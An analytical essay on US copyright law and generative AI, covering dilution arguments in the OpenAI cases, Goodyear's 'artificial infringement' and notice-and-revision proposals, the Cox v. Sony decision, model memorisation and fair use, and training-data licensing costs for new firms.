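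Their main example is the writer Joan Didion, who typed out Ernest Hemingway's stories as a teenager to learn how his sentences worked. They say that, by Chhabria's logic, she would have owed Hemingway something every time she published. But Chhabria had said that competition from one new work at a time would rarely matter, and Didion could not have produced books in the volume that generative AI can.

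The government's separation of training from outputs has another weakness. Its lawyers count the stories and songs that people will create with the models as a benefit of training, but they exclude competition from those outputs when they count the harm. It would be more consistent to consider the outputs for both purposes or for neither.

The US Copyright Office endorsed a form of dilution in its May 2025 report. The Justice Department told Stein he need not follow the report. Lee, who defends training on the basis of its history, also criticises the Copyright Office for adopting a new and untested theory.

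Authors Alliance calls dilution "ordinary competition", because copyright covers an author's expression and nobody owns a genre. The Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, makes the same argument about Julia Quinn, who wrote the *Bridgerton* novels and has no right to stop readers from choosing other romances. Chhabria answers that AI competes on a different scale. Authors Alliance replies that a rule made for AI will not stay confined to AI. A publisher that scanned a thousand romances to study their plots, and then hired writers to produce hundreds of new ones, might face the same claim. This objection is stronger than the Didion example because Authors Alliance accepts that the scale is unusual and points to the rule's effects outside AI.

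Sag, whose brief formally supports neither side, objects that dilution is a speculative, collective harm, while copyright gives each owner rights in a particular work. In the novel example, OpenAI could have left that one book out of training and built practically the same model, and the author would still have lost the sales. Chhabria avoids this difficulty by asking what happens when developers copy books in general. Sag (2024) had already argued that only infringing outputs should count as harm, and Chhabria rejected that view in *Kadrey*.

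But Sag now accepts that two other harms might count. The first occurs when a developer uses information extracted from a particular source to build a direct substitute for it. This argument could help newspapers if they can show that people get the substance of their reporting from ChatGPT and stop visiting their sites. The second occurs when a developer downloads pirated books even though lawful copies are available on the market. Sag thinks Stein will have to decide whether buying and scanning millions of printed books was a reasonable alternative. OpenAI replies that the loss of a single sale to the developer is too small to matter, and that it could have borrowed the books from libraries or bought them second-hand.

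ChatGPT Is Eating the World's *Summary judgment briefing gets pushed back in OpenAI MDL suit* (2026) reported in March that Stein had postponed the deadline for the final reply briefs from October 16 to November 6, 2026, and had not yet set a hearing date. The suits were still pending on November 20.

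## Infringing outputs: who is responsible, and how they affect the defence of training

Outputs that repeat an author's words may be rare, as OpenAI's chat logs suggest, but copyright owners want to know whom to sue when they occur. Most of Goodyear's work on generative AI addresses that question. His answer does not settle whether training is legal, though infringing outputs can weaken a developer's fair use defence.

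### Who caused the copy

In Goodyear's essay, a student named Shane gets lyrics from Claude that resemble Taylor Swift's "Love Story". Shane can be liable even though he did not notice the resemblance, and Goodyear thinks he could owe tens of thousands of dollars. Yet Shane did not ask for Swift's work, and Anthropic did not want Claude to copy her.

Goodyear's *Issues in Science and Technology* essay places this problem in the history of copying. When people copied by hand, the infringer was obvious. With machines, several parties could be involved in making one copy. A company might run a remote video recorder, for example, while a customer chose the programmes. Courts handled such cases by requiring that a direct infringer be the one who caused the copying, a requirement called volition. One court asked "who actually presses the button", and in the recorder case that was the customer.

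Goodyear calls infringement carried out through generative AI "artificial infringement" and treats it as the next stage. He argues that it will usually be hard to show that any person acted with volition in these cases. Users like Shane don't ask for a protected work and may not recognise one. Most developers try to prevent infringing outputs and cannot predict exactly what their systems will produce. He allows for exceptions, such as a user who deliberately defeats the safeguards or a developer whose system is almost certain to infringe most of the time.

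Goodyear concludes that courts should treat the AI system as the direct infringer because it determines the words. The system would be a fictitious legal person, like a corporation. He finds support in the Copyright Office's refusal to register AI-generated works on the ground that neither the user nor the developer has enough control over the expression.

The conclusion does not quite follow, because a judge who finds that no person caused the copy could decide that there is no direct infringer. The comparison with registration is also loose, because a person can infringe without the creative control that authorship requires, for example by photocopying a page.

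### Notice-and-revision

An AI system has no money, so copyright owners would have to recover from people through secondary liability. Goodyear would hold a user or developer liable for encouraging the system to infringe. He would also hold developers to a test he calls notice-and-revision. If Swift's publisher told Anthropic about Shane's lyrics, Anthropic would have to act to prevent similar infringements and could be liable if it did nothing.

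The test resembles the rule for websites, which can be liable if they know of specific infringing material and leave it up. But a website can delete a file, while a developer has to change how its system behaves, perhaps by refusing certain prompts, screening outputs or retraining the model. A filter that blocks the exact words of "Love Story" would miss Shane's lyrics, which only resemble them. Goodyear does not specify how similar a later output must be.

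This approach is based on the intent-based framework of *Infringing Information Architectures*, which Goodyear draws from how courts and Congress have refined secondary liability. He defines a company as intending an infringement if it knows of the specific allegation and then acts, or fails to act, in a way that is "substantially certain" to assist the infringement. A developer could therefore intend infringement in this sense without wanting it to happen, by leaving the system unchanged after receiving a notice.

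Goodyear prefers this to automatic liability partly because courts have generally not held companies liable for merely offering a product with substantial lawful uses. He also doubts that automatic liability would deter infringement, since developers cannot precisely control outputs.

The magazine printed two replies in its next issue, under the title *AI and Copyright Law*. In one, a management professor at New York University argued that the user should remain responsible. Nobody holds a photocopier liable for its misuse, the professor wrote, and Shane could have checked his lyrics with plagiarism software before he posted them.

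Goodyear is not known to have replied to this objection, but his essay notes that users often cannot tell that an output infringes, which is part of an answer. The photocopier comparison also helps him, because Shane, unlike a person using a photocopier, never saw the original. The objection is stronger for the recording and the YouTube post, because those were Shane's own acts. Goodyear does not explain whether Shane would still be liable for them if Claude were treated as the infringer.

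A law professor at the University of Texas thought the AI system's legal personality was an unnecessary way to limit developers' liability, and proposed negligence instead, which would require developers to take reasonable precautions when designing their systems. Notice-and-revision lets developers wait for complaints, even though their early design choices affect the risk to every copyright owner. That criticism is persuasive, but under a negligence rule developers would not know in advance which precautions a court would consider reasonable.

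### *Cox v. Sony*

Goodyear wrote the essay and the article before the US Supreme Court decided *Cox Communications, Inc. v. Sony Music Entertainment* (2026). The decision makes notice-and-revision much harder for a court to adopt. Over about two years, Cox, an internet provider with six million subscribers, received 163,148 notices identifying connections used to infringe copyright. It sent warnings and suspended accounts, but it terminated only 32 subscribers for infringement, according to the record companies, while it cut off hundreds of thousands for not paying their bills. A jury awarded the companies $1 billion. All nine justices agreed that Cox was not liable for contributing to its subscribers' infringement.

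Justice Clarence Thomas, writing for seven justices, held that a provider is liable on this basis only if it intended people to use its service to infringe. A copyright owner can prove this intent by showing that the provider actively encouraged infringement or that its service has no substantial lawful use. Knowing about infringement and doing too little to prevent it is not enough.

A developer that ignores a notice about Shane's lyrics fits that last description. It has not encouraged anyone to infringe, and Claude has many lawful uses. Goodyear's definition of intent is also close to the standard used by the appeals court that the justices reversed. *Contributory Copyright Infringement* (2026) explains that the appeals court had required specific knowledge and proof that infringement was substantially certain to result from continued service. In *U.S. Supreme Court Narrows Secondary Liability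 in Copyright Law*, Ochoa (2026) thinks Thomas seemingly rejected the older test of knowledge plus material contribution, on which Goodyear built notice-and-revision.

Justice Sonia Sotomayor agreed with the result but would have kept other forms of secondary liability available. She accepted that a person can intend a consequence by acting with the knowledge that it is substantially certain to follow. That is nearly Goodyear's position, but only Justice Ketanji Brown Jackson joined her, and even Sotomayor thought the evidence against Cox was insufficient.

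Scholars disagree about the decision. Goldstein (2026), in *Prof. Goldstein on Cox v. Sony (Excerpt from His Treatise)*, calls it "ill-considered" and thinks it serves neither copyright owners nor users. Cotropia and Gibson (2026), in *Getting Online Copyright Right*, defend it as a workable rule for companies that merely carry data. They acknowledge that it leaves hosting platforms in an uncertain position, because a platform may now deny intent even after a specific notice.

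One early ruling gives notice-and-revision some support. In *Grecco v. Twitter*, a photographer alleged that Twitter had ignored more than 100 takedown notices. The judge let the claims proceed because Cox, unlike Twitter, had at least tried to discourage infringement, according to Frankfurt Kurnit's *How courts are starting to apply Cox* (2026). But the judge had to assume the allegations were true, and the ruling is hard to reconcile with Thomas's view that failing to act is not enough for liability.

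Many copyright owners have given up this kind of claim in the AI suits. The New York Times and the Daily News dropped their claims that OpenAI and Microsoft materially contributed to infringement by users. Judge Stein dismissed those claims permanently and did not let the newspapers add new ones against Microsoft, according to ChatGPT Is Eating the World's *Judge Stein denies News Plaintiffs leave to add new contributory infringement claim* (2026). Disney, Warner Bros. and NBCUniversal are still pressing a claim against the image generator Midjourney. They argue that *Cox* allows claims that a company intentionally promoted infringement, according to Law360's *Disney, Warner Fight AI Co.'s Bid To Trim Copyright Case*.

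*Cox* therefore creates a problem for Goodyear's proposal. If Claude is the direct infringer and Anthropic is liable only secondarily, Swift may win a judgment against a system that has no assets to pay it. A similar problem could arise in CNN's suit against Perplexity, which argues that it cannot be liable for its "answer engine's" automated responses to users' prompts, as Law360's *AI Co. Perplexity Moves To Trim CNN Infringement Suit* reports. If a judge accepted that defence and then applied *Cox*, CNN might have nobody to sue except users.

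Vicarious liability could fill the gap. It applies to a party that profits directly from another's infringement and has the right and ability to supervise the infringer. The Court did not review it in *Cox*. Anthropic supervises Claude far more closely than an internet provider supervises its subscribers. If a court also found that Anthropic profited directly from the infringement, treating Claude as the infringer could make the company liable even without notice. Goodyear rejects liability modelled on principals and agents because he wants to avoid that result. Congress could still enact notice-and-revision as he designed it.

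### Memorised works and the fair use defence

An infringing output can also be evidence about what happened in training. Cooper and Grimmelmann (2024), in *The Files Are in the Computer*, say a model has memorised a work if someone can reconstruct a near-exact copy of a substantial portion of the work from the model. When the New York Times gave GPT-4 the beginning of one of the newspaper's articles, the model continued with hundreds of words almost identical to the original. OpenAI replied that the newspaper had manipulated the system and that ordinary users do not behave this way.

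Cooper and Grimmelmann think this reply places the copying at the wrong stage, because a model memorises text during training and the prompt only brings it out. They conclude that a model that has memorised a work is itself a copy of that work under copyright law, though they take no position on whether such copies infringe.

The economist Tyler Cowen mocked the Times's argument by claiming that anyone could find the same article in a toothpick by measuring it precisely enough and translating the result into English. The comparison fails because the toothpick has no connection with the article, so all of the text would have to come from the choice of where to measure. The Times supplied only an opening, and the model produced the rest.

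A fair use defence of training is weaker if the model recites text it was trained on. Training is no longer a non-expressive use if the author's expression reaches a reader. Copying the entire work becomes harder to justify, since Google's defence of scanning whole books relied on showing the public only snippets. A chatbot that supplies a full article may also replace a sale. Even if a model recites nothing, a developer that releases it for download may be distributing copies of the works the model has memorised.

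Filters can strengthen the defence by keeping memorised text from users. In *Bartz*, Judge Alsup noted that Anthropic had put software between Claude and its users to stop infringing outputs, and he compared it to Google's limits on snippets. But a filter leaves the memorised text inside the model, and a company that releases the model cannot make other people use the filter.

Developers can also reduce memorisation by changing what they train on. *Contributory Copyright Infringement* is too optimistic in suggesting that removing a book from the dataset would prevent the model from quoting it. Reviews and fan sites quote popular books, and many websites reproduce song lyrics, so the model could still learn passages from those sources.

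Goodyear recommends both kinds of measures to prevent harmful outputs, but does not connect them to fair use. Still, one can reasonably infer from Alsup's reasoning that following this advice will make a developer's training easier to defend.

### Why the proposal leaves training open

*Concord Music Group v. Anthropic* is close to Shane's story and raises both questions. Eight music publishers allege that Anthropic trained Claude on their lyrics and that Claude then gave those lyrics to users. In October 2025 the US District Court for the Northern District of California let the suit continue (*Order Denying Motion to Dismiss First Amended Complaint*, 2025). If the court accepted Goodyear's theory, Claude would be the direct infringer for the lyrics it produced, but the court would still have to decide whether Anthropic could lawfully copy the publishers' lyrics for training.

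Under Goodyear's volition test, a developer directly infringes by making those earlier copies unless it has a defence such as fair use. This is an inference, since he applies the test only to outputs. The developer's employees decide which works to gather, and they download them before the finished model exists. Copying a file also involves none of the unpredictability that makes an output hard to attribute to anyone.

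The copy inside the model is a harder case, because a developer does not pick which works the model memorises and might therefore deny causing that copy. One reply, suggested by Cooper and Grimmelmann's work, is that the amount a model memorises depends on the developer's choices about data and training. Goranin (2025), in *A Deep Look at Copyright’s Volitional Conduct Doctrine and Generative Artificial Intelligence*, treats volition as a question of proximate cause, meaning whether an act is connected closely enough to a harm for the law to assign responsibility. He thinks a developer's precautions may be relevant, but that volition complements fair use and cannot resolve these cases alone.

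*Cox* affects training mainly when one company helps another train a model. In *Nazemian v. NVIDIA*, authors allege that NVIDIA gave customers scripts for downloading and preparing The Pile, a dataset that contained pirated books. NVIDIA compared its AI toolkit to Cox's internet service. Frankfurt Kurnit explains that the judge considered the scripts separately from the toolkit and found it plausible that they had no lawful use. *Cox* does not help a developer against the claim that it made training copies itself. The dismissals in the OpenAI suits thus left the fair use question open, and Stein was due to take it up soon, according to *Friends of the Court Flock to the OpenAI Copyright Fight* (Hendrix, 2026).

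### Market entry and training licences

Goodyear's worry that automatic liability for outputs would deter new firms is more relevant to training, though applying it to licences for training data is an inference. *Worried About AI Monopoly?* (Carrier and Slater, 2025) makes the argument about licences directly.

Carrier and Slater point out that no official register lists copyrighted works and their owners, so a new firm would have to spend heavily on finding owners before it could pay them. Meta and Google can already train on what people post to their services, and Google has scanned 40 million books. Carrier and Slater also think most creators would gain little. Stability AI was worth about $1 billion when its image generator became prominent, and it had trained the generator on more than two billion images. If the company had given its entire value to artists, they would have received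 about 50 cents an image.

The copyright blog Copyhype (2025) replied that AI companies pay their engineers, chip suppliers and power companies, and nobody calls those payments a threat to competition. Unlicensed data is expensive too. Anthropic hired the former head of partnerships for Google's book-scanning project and spent tens of millions of dollars on its own scanning project. Copyhype expects a licensing market to offer ready-made datasets at different prices, which would help firms that cannot afford to build their own.

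If a licensed collection costs $20 million, it takes 40% of a new firm's $50 million budget but only 0.4% of a large company's $5 billion. Carrier and Slater are therefore right that a fixed fee is harder on the smaller firm. But the cost of scanning books is also largely fixed, so free use would not remove the large company's advantage. A copyright owner could also charge small firms less, while a small firm that scans its own books cannot count on a similar discount from its suppliers.

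Goodyear's argument applies only partly to licences. His concern about costs for new firms applies to both licences and automatic liability for outputs, but automatic liability also exposes a developer to claims it cannot foresee or budget for. A developer chooses which works to copy and knows the price of a licence before training. While the law remains unsettled, a licence can even protect a small firm from an unpredictable lawsuit.

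The effect on new firms is a reason to care about the cost of licences, but it cannot by itself establish fair use. Otherwise a start-up could justify copying any expensive work it needed, including software or a database that the owner licenses to others.
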